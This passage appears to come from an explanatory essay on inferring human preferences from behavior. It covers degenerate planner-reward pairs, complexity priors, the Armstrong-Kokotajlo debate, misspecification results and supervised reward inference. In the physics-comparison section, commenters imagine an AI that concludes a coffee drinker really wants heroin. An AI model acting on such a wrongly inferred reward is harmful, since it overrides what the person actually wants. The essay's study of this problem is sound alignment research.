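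An observer who can't choose between R and −R might try to average over them. If R gets probability w and −R gets 1 − w, the expected value of a plan whose value under R is V is

wV − (1 − w)V = (2w − 1)V

When w is exactly one half, every plan has an expected value of zero, so the observer has no basis for choosing between them. If w is slightly above one half, the best plan is the one that is best for R, and if w is slightly below, it is the one that is worst for R. A simplicity prior does move w away from one half, but the direction may depend on something as incidental as where the minus sign goes.

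### Counting the bits for the assistant

Suppose an observer has the assistant's complete table of 64 responses, which takes 128 bits to write out. The observer notices that 59 of the responses are the ones that, according to the world model, would lead to the outcome "The user is well informed". The other five look like mistakes. This suggests an intended pair with the following parts.

| Part | Where it belongs | Bits |
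|---|---|---|
| Name of the target | reward | 6 |
| Routine for choosing responses that lead to the target | planner | 40 |
| Five exceptions at 8 bits each | planner | 40 |
| Total | | 86 |

Each exception takes 6 bits to specify which of the 64 requests it concerns and 2 bits to specify which of the 4 responses the assistant gives. The total excludes the world model because we assume the observer already knows the environment.

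The saving of 42 bits reflects a real regularity in the assistant's behavior. There are 2^128 possible tables but fewer than 2^87 programs of 86 bits or less, so fewer than one table in two trillion has a description this short.

This regularity shortens the degenerate pairs as well as the intended one. A degenerate pair can use the 86-bit program, which produces the same 64 responses as the written-out table, and add its wrapper to that. With wrappers of at most 5 bits, each of the three degenerate pairs takes at most 91 bits, and the prior favors the intended pair over each of them by at most 32 to one. If a degenerate pair had to include the written-out table instead, it would take 133 bits with a 5-bit wrapper. That is 47 more than the intended pair, and the prior would favor the intended pair by about 140 trillion to one.

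The 91-bit program for the indifferent pair still contains the phrase "The user is well informed", the routine that looks for responses leading to that outcome, and the five exceptions that override the routine. All of this now belongs to the planner, and the official reward is zero. Both pairs make full use of the regularity the observer found in the table, and they differ only in which part of the program is called the agent's goal.

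If 86 bits is the shortest description, and the three degenerate pairs and the mirror image of the intended pair each take 91 bits, then the intended pair is 32 times as probable as each of the others and gets 89 percent of the probability shared among the five. An observer who trusted the prior would therefore favor the intended pair. But this advantage comes entirely from the wrappers, and any program that produced the table in fewer than 81 bits with no reference to a target would put all three degenerate pairs ahead.

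### Charging for running time

K doesn't depend on a program's running time, which might seem to explain why the shortest descriptions include degenerate pairs. To choose one of four responses, the greedy planner has to find the reward of each, and each time it has to run π and compare the answers. It therefore runs π four times when once would be enough. A measure that included running time would penalize it.

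Two such measures exist. Levin's Kt, as defined by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and so charges one extra bit each time the running time doubles. The measure KT charges for time in full. Allender, Grochow and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems*, define it for programs that can produce any single bit of an object on request, and add the number of steps this takes to the length. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt both to pairs. With l for length and t for the time that the planner takes when it runs on the reward,

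Kt(p, R) = min [ l(p) + l(R) + log t ]

KT(p, R) = min [ l(p) + l(R) + t ]

Neither measure counts against the indifferent pair. Its planner doesn't use the reward, so it takes about as long as the fastest suitable way of producing π. The borrowing argument still applies, because the indifferent pair can use whatever program the intended pair uses to produce behavior, with the same running time and a small wrapper.

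To handle the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner receive the reward function's source code instead of only its values. The planner checks whether the code has the form "run π, then return 1 if the answer matches". If so, it extracts π and runs it once; otherwise, it searches for the best action in the ordinary way. It returns the same output as the greedy planner for every reward function, so it is a faster implementation of the same planner. This is Proposition 10, whose proof they only sketch. Letting a planner read source code is an additional assumption, but the argument depends little on it, because the indifferent pair doesn't need it.

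In the assistant example, penalizing computation time can even make things worse. Suppose the routine takes 1,000 steps to work out a response, because it has to consult the world model, while finding a line in a written-out table takes 64. Like the bit counts, these numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the few steps that a wrapper takes.

| Pair | Length | Steps | Kt | KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
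| Intended pair | 86 | 1,000 | 96 | 1,086 |
| Indifferent pair, using the 86-bit program | 91 | 1,000 | 101 | 1,091 |
| Greedy pair, using the 86-bit program, without the source-code trick | 91 | 4,000 | 103 | 4,091 |
| Indifferent pair, using the written-out table | 133 | 64 | 139 | 197 |

Under Kt, the gap between the intended pair and the indifferent pair is 5 bits, as under K, and the greedy planner's extra work adds only 2 bits. KT penalizes the greedy pair heavily, but it also penalizes the intended pair, and an indifferent planner that looks up its answers in a table clearly scores best. Working out what would serve a goal takes time, so a heavy penalty on time favors agents that don't do it.

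Speed priors also exist, which favor fast explanations. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) introduces one based on Kt and proves a limit on its prediction errors when a reasonably fast process generates the data. Like Hutter's guarantee for the simplicity prior, this limit concerns prediction and can't be used to tell two compatible pairs apart.

### Restricting the planner or the reward

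Another idea is to limit the complexity of the reward alone, on the grounds that people's basic wants are simple even if their thinking is not. The indifferent pair passes any such limit, because no reward function is simpler than zero. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone also fails, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. The intended planner takes 80 bits in the example, so tightening the limit would exclude it long before the greedy one.

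Limiting the lengths of both the reward and the planner could in principle exclude all three degenerate pairs and still admit the intended one, for example with limits of 10 bits for the reward and 80 for the planner. But an observer could only choose those numbers by already knowing how the intended pair divides its bits, and a few bits of slack would admit that pair's mirror image.

Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all the complexity in either the planner or the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that other degenerate pairs split the complexity in whatever proportion is required. Such a pair can use any simple rule that divides the situations into two groups. In one group the planner ignores the reward and returns what π does,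 and in the other it greedily maximizes a reward for doing what π does. For the assistant, the planner could answer requests 1 to 32 by rote while the reward covers 33 to 64. The planner and reward are then similarly complex, and a joint description still needs the 86-bit program only once. They don't claim that this is the simplest pair that meets the requirement, only that there is no reason to think a sensible pair would be simpler.

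They also remark that most of these proposals come from a desire to get around the theorem, not from a principled view of planners and rewards. The example supports this remark, because its intended pair has a 6-bit reward and an 80-bit planner, so requiring equal complexity would exclude the pair that the requirement was meant to protect. There is also no obvious reason why describing what someone wants should take as long as describing how they try to get it.

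In a discussion of his post, Armstrong argues that excluding the known degenerate pairs would still leave a great many other reward functions, many of them simpler than the intended one. He agrees that excluding any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but says that by the time the observer has excluded them all, the exclusions amount to a handwritten definition of the intended reward. The mixed pairs make this plausible, because every short rule for dividing 64 requests into two groups produces another mixed pair.

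Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that similar tricks would defeat many other measures of simplicity. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post when it reappeared in a series on learning human values, found the proof suggestive but noted that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every kind of regularization (the penalties that machine learning methods place on complicated models). His caution seems right, because the proof needs a measure under which a program that contains another program is more complex only by the code added around it. A penalty on the size of a neural network's weights does not obviously have this property, since a network that represents the reward can't reuse a separate planning network just by referring to it.

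## The dispute over whether the intended description is longer

A simplicity prior favors the degenerate pairs over the intended pair only if the intended pair is longer than the shortest compatible pair by more than the length a wrapper adds. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is, but they don't prove it. Their Conjecture 9 is that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable pair for a human policy does not have close to the minimum description length. By a reasonable pair they mean one that agrees with people's judgments about rationality. Nobody has formally defined this, and a formal definition would probably solve the original problem, because an algorithm could search for the pair that fit it best. They therefore describe their arguments for the conjecture as "mostly qualitative".

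### The case for the conjecture

Human errors are systematic and detailed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring by Dan Ariely and colleagues, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of someone's wants and errors has to include not just the name of this effect but also its size, the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how susceptible that person is to it.

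A planner and a reward function together determine the size of the error in every state, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure as the regret of the policy p(R) under R. The intended pair therefore contains a great deal of numerical information about bias. The degenerate pairs contain almost none, because the agent never makes an error under the indifferent and greedy pairs and loses exactly 1 at every step under the anti-greedy pair. People may overlook how much information the intended pair contains because they judge one another easily. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to social skills, which also feel simple but are very hard to program.

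The policy might already contain all that detail, however, so they also argue that the policy doesn't determine what counts as an error. American and Indian observers in a study by Joan Miller explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices conflict with standard decision theory, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their values. A particular division into wants and errors therefore also contains information about the culture and history of whoever made it.

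The last argument is that people have spent thousands of years looking for a simple way to divide behavior into wants and errors and haven't found one. Economists' revealed preference comes closest to an explicit method, but it assumes that people choose what they want. Taken literally, it implies that anyone who fails at something achievable wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call the failed search indicative but not a proof.

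The earlier version of the paper had a theorem in place of the conjecture. It assumed that describing the policy together with its biases takes more than 5C bits beyond describing the policy alone, where C is the constant whose size the conference reviewer questioned. The same reviewer objected that this was a strong assumption without a justification, and that the 5 seemed contrived to make the proof work (NeurIPS, 2018). The reviewer found the authors' response convincing and raised the score, but the published version still drops the theorem and argues for the claim in words.

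### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments hardly count against the opposite view, that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. He called this view the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. The theorem about degenerate pairs is consistent with it, because those pairs are built from the shortest program for the policy. If that program is the intended pair's, each degenerate pair is slightly longer than the intended pair.

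He accepts that the intended pair is complicated, but human behavior comes from a huge, messy neural network in a varied environment, so any program that generates it will be long. The details of anchoring don't establish how long the intended pair is relative to the shortest alternative, which is what matters. In his view, the long search for a simple method doesn't settle the question either. Physicists haven't found a complete theory after centuries of work, and many people still think simplicity could in principle lead to one.

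Kokotajlo doesn't believe the hypothesis. He suspects that a simplicity prior is insufficient, and objects only to Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments for that conclusion. But he offers a case in which people seem to use simplicity this way. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. An observer can say that he wants to help the poor and add a separate excuse for each of these facts, or can say that he wants people to think he cares. Many observers would prefer the shorter explanation and conclude that he doesn't care about the poor.

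### What a few bits are worth

A simplicity prior is very sensitive to the disputed difference in length. Let d be the number of bits by which the intended pair exceeds the shortest program for the policy, and let w be the cost of a wrapper. The odds in favor of the intended pair over any one degenerate pair are then

2^(w − d)

With wrappers of 5 bits, as in the example of the assistant, the odds change quickly.

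| Extra length of the intended pair, d | Intended pair against one degenerate pair |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 32 to 1 in favor |
| 5 bits | even |
| 10 bits | 32 to 1 against |
| 40 bits | about 34 billion to 1 against |

The first row is the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. For the last row, suppose someone finds a 46-bit program for the assistant's table. It might be a rule such as "warn if the request mentions a risk, otherwise answer in full", with a few exceptions and no reference to whether the user ends up well informed. Each degenerate pair can use this program and takes 51 bits, while the intended pair still takes 86. More observation can't reverse the odds, because the observer already knows the whole table. The observer would need an additional assumption worth 35 bits to make the intended pair as probable as one degenerate rival. The intended pair would still be 32 times as probable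 as its mirror image, but that helps little when both are so improbable.

At 8 bits per character, 40 bits is five characters of text. The prior therefore favors the intended pair only if the hypothesis is almost exactly right, while the conjecture can be wrong about nearly all the detail it attributes to human bias and still be right about the result.

### Whether the policy already contains the errors

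Most of the exchange between Armstrong and Kokotajlo concerned the extra information in the intended pair. Kokotajlo argued that a pair can contain more information than the policy without being more complex. The shortest program for a policy also contains information that the policy lacks, such as how the program is written, yet the policy's complexity is defined as that program's length. He compared this to replacing a long row of nines with the phrase "20-digits of 9's", which is shorter than the row even though it also contains the spelling of "digits".

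Armstrong answered that he was not looking inside the program. His point was about the planner and the reward function themselves, however anyone encodes them. The intended pair implies that anchoring is a bias and that paying more for better-tasting chocolate isn't, and the policy alone implies neither. This answer seems right. A short routine can compute both the policy π and the bias function B from a pair, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the two together:

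K(p, R) ≥ K(π, B) − constant

Armstrong explained why this should make the intended pair longer by comparing two zipped files, each compressed as far as possible. Both contain the same first picture, which stands for the policy. The second picture, which stands for the facts about bias, is blank in one file and large and complicated in the other. If the complicated picture is even slightly independent of the first, the file containing it has to be larger.

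The analogy depends on that independence, because if the second picture were a photographic negative of the first, a few extra bytes would be enough to produce it. Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong was assuming what he needed to prove, since under the hypothesis the intended pair compresses to about the same size as the policy. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy. But he said that someone would have to support that claim, and that it was evidence against the claim that nobody had found such a method. His argument from information then rests on the same evidence as the argument from the long search.

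Armstrong had also measured the missing information by counting programs. Suppose n programs output the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that outputs both the policy and the bias function. Someone who has the policy can identify that shortest program by its position in a list of the n programs, which takes log₂(n) bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand programs and 40 for a trillion. Armstrong noted that little information is missing if this program is close in length to the shortest one that outputs only the policy. Each extra bit of length can roughly double the number of programs for one policy, so a small difference in length leaves only a short list.

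The numerical detail about biases probably adds less to the length of the intended pair than Armstrong and Mindermann suggest. The policy already includes how much more people pay for chocolate after seeing a high number. It doesn't include a standard of error, such as the rule that the digits of a social security number don't affect what chocolate is worth to someone. Given that rule, an observer can calculate many of the individual errors. Similarly, an observer who has the assistant's table, the 6-bit name of the target and the 40-bit routine can find all five mistakes by comparison, without a list of them. If the shortest program for the table already contains the name and the routine, as the hypothesis implies, even those 46 bits add no length.

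Disagreement about what counts as an error is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose there are 1,024 acceptable accounts of a person, each 10 bits longer than the shortest program for the policy. Each has 1/1,024 of the weight of a pair with no extra length, so together they have as much weight as one such pair. Variation between cultures and moods may make any one account long without making it unlikely that some acceptable account is right. The disagreement remains a serious problem if the accounts imply very different ways of helping the person.

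Armstrong has often put the conjecture in a stronger form. In a talk, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as a typical example of the simplest explanations of human behavior. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly claims that assuming everyone is rational is simpler than the machinery of human empathy, at least for a generic observer that isn't human. The assumption is short, but the whole explanation need not be, because the reward function then has to account for the assistant's five mistakes too. If the shortest program for the assistant's table takes 86 bits, a fully rational account takes 86 bits plus a wrapper, which is longer than the intended pair. The rational account can be shorter only if the behavior has a shorter program, which Conjecture 9 was supposed to establish.

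### Near relatives of the degenerate pairs

Armstrong told Kokotajlo that the three degenerate pairs did not worry him much, since two bits of information would exclude them. He worried more about closely related pairs, such as the mixed pairs, because excluding all of those would again amount to defining the intended pair by hand. Kokotajlo replied that if his hypothesis is true, the observer doesn't need to exclude anything, because all these related pairs are longer than the intended pair.

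Rohin Shah argued that if N pairs have roughly the same complexity as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the shortest is about 1/N, and N is very large. Kokotajlo replied that similar complexity is not the same complexity. Anyone can add a pointless twist to a theory and get another of similar length, but a search for the shortest theory will still return the original.

If the hypothesis is true and no wrapper is the beginning of another, all the rivals that add a single wrapper to the intended pair have at most the same total weight as the intended pair. It therefore keeps at least half of the probability that it shares with them, however many there are. This is because the weights 2^(−w) of all the wrappers add up to at most one, for the same reason that the weights of programs do. A thousand rivals, each 5 bits longer, would together have about 31 times the weight of the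 intended pair, but there are only 32 strings of 5 bits, so no language has that many wrappers of that length.

This calculation supports Kokotajlo on what follows from the hypothesis, but it gives no reason to believe the hypothesis. In using 1/N, Shah assumes that the correct pair is no more likely than its rivals to be the shortest. He saw the appeal of assuming, in physics with unlimited data, that the simplest theory is the correct one, but he thought the same assumption was "flatly false" for planners and rewards.

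### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also objected that the argument for degenerate pairs would prove too much. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L its laws, and E everything that ever happens in it. Then

L(C) = E

which has the same form as p(R) = π. This equation has degenerate solutions as well. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the laws could consist of the statement that E happens, or the initial conditions could be E and the laws could do nothing. Both solutions can borrow the shortest program for E. If borrowing were enough to show that simplicity can't identify what people want, it would also show that simplicity can't identify the laws of nature. Kokotajlo expects that few philosophers of science would accept that conclusion on such grounds.

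In Armstrong's view, physicists predict E, which corresponds to predicting π. Dividing π into wants and errors is a separate step that even an ideal reasoner with infinite data couldn't complete without further assumptions. Kokotajlo countered that physicists also need to divide E, into laws and conditions, when they ask what would have happened in other circumstances. To work out what would have followed if someone had put the nuclear launch codes on the internet, they change the conditions and keep the laws. If the law is just "E happens", they would have to conclude that nothing would have been different.

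One commenter pointed out that a program that predicts what comes next can take the altered circumstances as input, so it doesn't need to separate laws from conditions. Another observed that the laws apply at every moment, so the history of the universe contains many examples of their application. By contrast, an observer sees the planner applied only to the agent's own reward function.

The 59 responses in the assistant's table that fit the target are all examples of the planner combined with that target, and they are good evidence for the 86-bit program as a whole. The table has no example of the same planner combined with another target, so it gives the observer no evidence about where in the program the planner ends and the reward begins. The degenerate pairs differ from the intended one only in where they draw that line.

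Armstrong returned to the comparison in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagined a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Both theories give the same predictions, so no data could favor one over the other, but physicists don't need to choose between them. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also predict the same behavior, yet a machine built to satisfy one would act very differently from one built to satisfy the other.

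A commenter on that post described an AI that sees someone drink a lot of coffee and concludes that he doesn't really want it and drinks it because of some limitation. By similar reasoning, the AI could conclude that he wants heroin and is mistaken not to try it, since he would behave like someone who wanted heroin once he had tried it. Both accounts can fit everything he does. Another commenter noted that even the choice between Einstein and the angels would affect the behavior of an agent that cared about angels. Physics therefore avoids the problem only because hardly anyone cares about the parts of a theory that don't affect its predictions. An observer who wants to help someone needs to know the reward function, which is such a part.

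### What would settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in a c-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, and that every compatible pair has a mirror image within c bits of its own length. Neither theorem gives the length of the intended pair, which is well above the minimum according to Conjecture 9 but equal to it according to the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis.

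Compression alone can't show which claim is right, because it gives only upper limits on description lengths, and proving either claim for a person would also require a lower limit. Proving that the intended pair is the shortest would mean ruling out every shorter program for the policy. Proving that it is much longer would mean ruling out every short program for a reasonable pair, which would also require a definition of "reasonable".

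Evidence about how people produce their behavior would be more useful. If the brain stores what a person wants separately from the machinery that pursues it, the shortest program for that person's behavior might well separate them too. If wants are spread across habits, emotions and reflexes, the observer has to add the separation, and five extra characters of description are enough to make the intended pair billions of times less probable than a degenerate one. Shah would be "astonished" if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behavior. Kokotajlo expects better theories of the mind to replace the planner and the reward with many components, and he thinks people may then need a philosophical debate about which components a machine should serve and which it should try to improve on. He also mentions the stranger possibility that the shortest program simulates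 a simple universe whose inhabitants have written out the person's policy, then copies the policy from them.

For these reasons, the conjecture seems more likely than the hypothesis in the case of people, though Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments for it are not the best.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's mechanism might not be enough to identify its preferences. In his talk, Armstrong described an agent whose design is fully known, with one component for knowledge and another for preferences, both feeding into its choice of action. If someone erases the labels, an observer can swap the two and the diagram still fits. Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, asked whether a richer notion of preference would help, since wanting something usually makes a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion was needed. He said that assuming a particular arrangement of components,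 as he had done in the talk, excludes a great many interpretations but not nearly enough. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it wouldn't without a function that takes a snapshot of the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

The hypothesis is easier to test on small artificial agents, with a strict limit on running time and a programming language simple enough for a computer to run every program up to a certain length. Researchers could build one agent from an explicit goal and a search procedure and another from a collection of habits, and check whether the shortest program that produces each agent's behavior contains a goal. When Scott Garrabrant asked about agents that search, Armstrong made the related point that unrestricted search is a short algorithm that allows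 few interpretations, so an observer needs little extra information to find the right one. The hypothesis may well hold for such agents, but the result would carry over to people only if human behavior comes from something similar.

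## Assumptions that allow a reward to be recovered

An observer who can't rely on simplicity to find the intended pair can recover a reward only with assumptions or information that the agent's behavior doesn't provide. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a particular planner. An observer can also learn the planner from tasks whose rewards are already known, or look inside the agent at how it reaches its decisions.

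### Assuming a planner

Researchers usually assume that the agent is optimal, or that it is noisily optimal in one of two ways. One is the softmax planner from the cat example, also called the maximum causal entropy planner. The other is the Boltzmann-rational planner, which is similar but values each action as if the agent would act perfectly from then on.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where the observer assumes one planner and the agent uses another. Their observer knows the agent's whole policy and picks a reward function that would produce that policy under the assumed planner. They ask whether this reward function has the same best policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

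If the observer assumes the agent is optimal, that assumption must be exactly right to guarantee either the correct best policies or the correct ranking of all policies. The Boltzmann assumption still gives the right best policies if the agent takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. To get the whole ranking right under this assumption, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is. The same limit applies to ranking policies under the softmax planner assumption.

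People with systematic biases can easily violate the assumption that they take the best actions most often. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person in a grid who can see no more than four steps ahead. She goes to a reward at the bottom because she can't see the one at the top. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In the paper's experiments, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did when the observer knew which bias the person had.

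To recover a reward under any of the three planners, the observer also needs the right discount factor and the right model of the environment. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. They proved that however small the error in the discount factor or the model, the observer can't guarantee that the recovered reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. In 2022, they had thought that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct reward.

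Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the cat's discount factor is 0.51 and its owner assumes 0.50. Under her assumption, shaping can add 100 to the reward for going out, subtract 100 from the reward for staying out and subtract 200 from the reward for coming in without changing the predicted behavior. Going out now gives a reward of 100, but being outdoors afterwards is worth about 199 less than being indoors. Discounted at 0.50, that loss is about 99.5, so going out is still better by about 0.5. Discounted at 0.51, the loss is about 101.5, so staying in is better by about 1.5. Anyone who planned for the cat with this reward and the correct discount factor would keep it indoors.

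Few owners would choose a reward function with such large numbers in it, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward remains among them. A preference for simple rewards could help here. When the planner is fixed, complexity can't be shifted between the planner and the reward, so this preference no longer favors the degenerate pairs.

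Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed policy can lead to inferring the opposite reward. If a cat picks by softmax and gets 0.001 for each minute outdoors, it chooses the garden 50.01 percent of the time, and if it loses 0.001 instead, it chooses the garden 49.99 percent of the time. Their measure ignores the size of rewards, so it treats these two cats as opposites. Confusing them does little harm if the cat hardly cares. But a cat with strong preferences and a very noisy planner makes the same nearly even choices, so its behavior can't distinguish it from a cat that hardly cares.

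Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they too prove that a tiny error in the planner can produce a huge error in the reward. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an observer who sees her choose 1 infers that she wants high numbers. In fact she wants low ones but greatly overvalues a narrow range around the number she chose. Because the range is narrow, her behavior as a whole hardly differs from the observer's model. The example works only because her bias lies exactly around the choice the observer saw, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

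They also prove that the error stays small under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once raising a reward starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the average divergence between the assumed planner and the real one, so the limit on the error falls steadily as the assumed planner gets closer to the real one. They tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers shifted the assumed planner from near-optimal play toward a model of these players.

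Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which seldom exists, and measure errors in a way that can make opposite rewards look close. Both papers can be right, because the experiments by Hong and colleagues left only one number in the reward unknown, such as the position of the landing pad. An observer who already knows the rest of the reward can't get any potentials wrong. A better model of the planner is useful in that case, but the experiments don't show that it would be enough for an observer who starts with no idea what a person wants.

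*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) relaxes the assumption that people are equally careful about everything they want. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. In the paper's model, each feature of the task has a weight θ, for how much she cares about it, and an attention level β, for how consistently she acts on it. Her behavior depends only on the product βθ, so not caring about the distance to the laptop looks the same as forgetting to think about it.

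Their robot looks for features that vary more than they would if she were attending to them. It then tells her that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a physical robot arm, this method recovered rewards better than asking random questions or just collecting more demonstrations. It needs a list of features that might matter, which can come from a language model, and it assumes that people attend to a feature once the robot has mentioned it.

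### Learning from tasks with known rewards

An observer who knows what someone wanted in earlier tasks can learn how that person turns wants into actions. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). One of their algorithms trains a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates step-by-step planning, to predict policies from known rewards. The trained network serves as the planner p. Given a new policy, the algorithm keeps the network fixed and gradually adjusts a guessed reward until the network outputs that policy.

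They also tried to learn the planner and the rewards together, without known rewards. According to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train networks to predict rewards directly from behavior, without modeling the planner. Each training task needs recordings of behavior and a set of states labeled with their true rewards. The labeled states don't have to appear in the recordings. One network condenses a task's recordings into a list of numbers, and another uses that list to predict the reward of a given state. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error of these predictions. For a new task, the networks get recordings but no reward labels, and a separate reinforcement learning system finds a policy that does well on the predicted rewards.

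Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, the predicted reward approaches

R̄(s) = E[R(s) | recordings]

which is the average of all the rewards that might lie behind the recordings, weighted by their probabilities. The best policy for this average is also the best bet for someone who doesn't know which reward is the true one. This is because a return is a sum of rewards, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If the prediction is within δ of R̄ in every state, the resulting policy falls short of the best bet by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), or 20δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

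The theorem has several conditions:

- States and actions lie within closed, bounded ranges, returns are bounded, and rewards change continuously from state to state.
- The networks can represent R̄, and there is a common limit on how sharply they can respond to small changes in their input.
- Training finds the lowest possible error.
- The labeled states cover every part of the environment.
- The new recordings come from the same distribution as the training recordings.

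Nobody can normally guarantee that training a neural network finds the lowest possible error, so the theorem describes an ideal version of the method. The experiments are better evidence of how the method works in practice.

Some of these experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the reach task, the arm must move to a goal, and in the pick-place task, it must pick up an object and put it at the goal. A score of 1 means reaching the goal, and 0 means getting no closer. The table gives results for especially poor demonstrations, in which the arm circled the wrong place.

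| Training tasks | Labeled states per task | Reach | Pick-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Three standard imitation methods scored below zero on both tasks. In another pick-place experiment, the demonstrator reached toward the goal without picking anything up. Schwarzer and colleagues' method still scored 0.82, because its networks had learned what such gestures meant.

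Consistently wrong behavior was less of a problem than noisy behavior. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, anyone who has learned that rule can work out exactly where the goal is. Such an arm acts against its own goal, like the planner −p. Simplicity isn't a reliable way to distinguish −p from p, but labeled tasks are. The method failed mainly when the new policy explored states that the labels didn't cover, where the predicted reward was sometimes wrong in ways that the policy could exploit.

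Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a version of their method on the grid tasks from the 2019 paper, using demonstrators with six kinds of behavior, each with and without added noise. They scored each inferred reward by the share of the achievable reward that a perfect planner earned by following it. In every case, the new method scored close to the maximum and at least as high as the value iteration network.

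The known rewards supply information that behavior alone lacks. An observer who has only the assistant's table of 64 responses sees its planner applied to one target. Suppose someone could give the assistant a different target from the list of 64 outcomes, and most of its responses then led to that outcome, with a few mistakes. Under the indifferent planner the table would stay the same, under the greedy planner there would be no mistakes, and under the anti-greedy planner the responses would avoid the new outcome. This one labeled task would rule out all three, provided that the assistant uses the same planner for both targets. Without that assumption, the observer could still say that the assistant plans sensibly for the new target and ignores its reward the rest of the time.

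The method can also learn from the labels how likely each explanation is. If a researcher had records of 1,000 fathers who lost to their daughters at chess, and knew that 900 of them wanted to win, the method would learn that such a father wanted to win with 90% probability. It could not learn this figure from the moves alone. For a new father who made the same moves, the method could still give only this probability, and if it always guessed that the father wanted to win, it would be wrong about one father in ten.

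The method also requires researchers to know the rewards. In a simulation the programmer sets them, but a person who agrees to pursue a goal in an experiment may also want to finish early or impress the researcher. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to rewards that researchers have to estimate, for example from people's stated preferences.

The requirement that people show the same kind of behavior at deployment as in training is harder to meet. If a researcher pays fathers to win and trains a network on their games, the network will learn how fathers play when they are paid to win. A father who loses on purpose at home will then look like a weak player doing his best. Nothing in the training data shows that fathers may play differently at home, and recording more paid games wouldn't help.

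### Looking inside the agent

Two agents can take the same action for opposite reasons, and their internal workings may show the difference. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and chooses to call, which means staying in to compare hands, rather than fold. She has a full house, and of the 990 pairs of cards Bob might hold, only a pair of tens beats her, but Bob has been playing very confidently.

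A poker player may want money and think she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, her opponent, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and think from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. Armstrong and Mindermann write out an algorithm for each.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | her cards and the board | Bob's behavior |
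| Calls if that chance is | above one half | below one half |
| Estimate in this hand | high | low |
| Action | call | call |

Neither explanation is degenerate. In both, Alice acts sensibly on her beliefs, and an observer who could read her algorithm would know which reward to attribute to her.

However, reading it requires knowing what its variables stand for. When Alice wants Bob, her algorithm computes a number from his behavior and calls if the number is below one half. If the number is her chance of winning, she is trying to lose. If it is her chance of losing, the same algorithm describes a player who wants money. In written code, a reader can tell which it is from the variable's name, but a brain has no variable names. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the symbol grounding problem, the old question of how a symbol inside a system gets its meaning.

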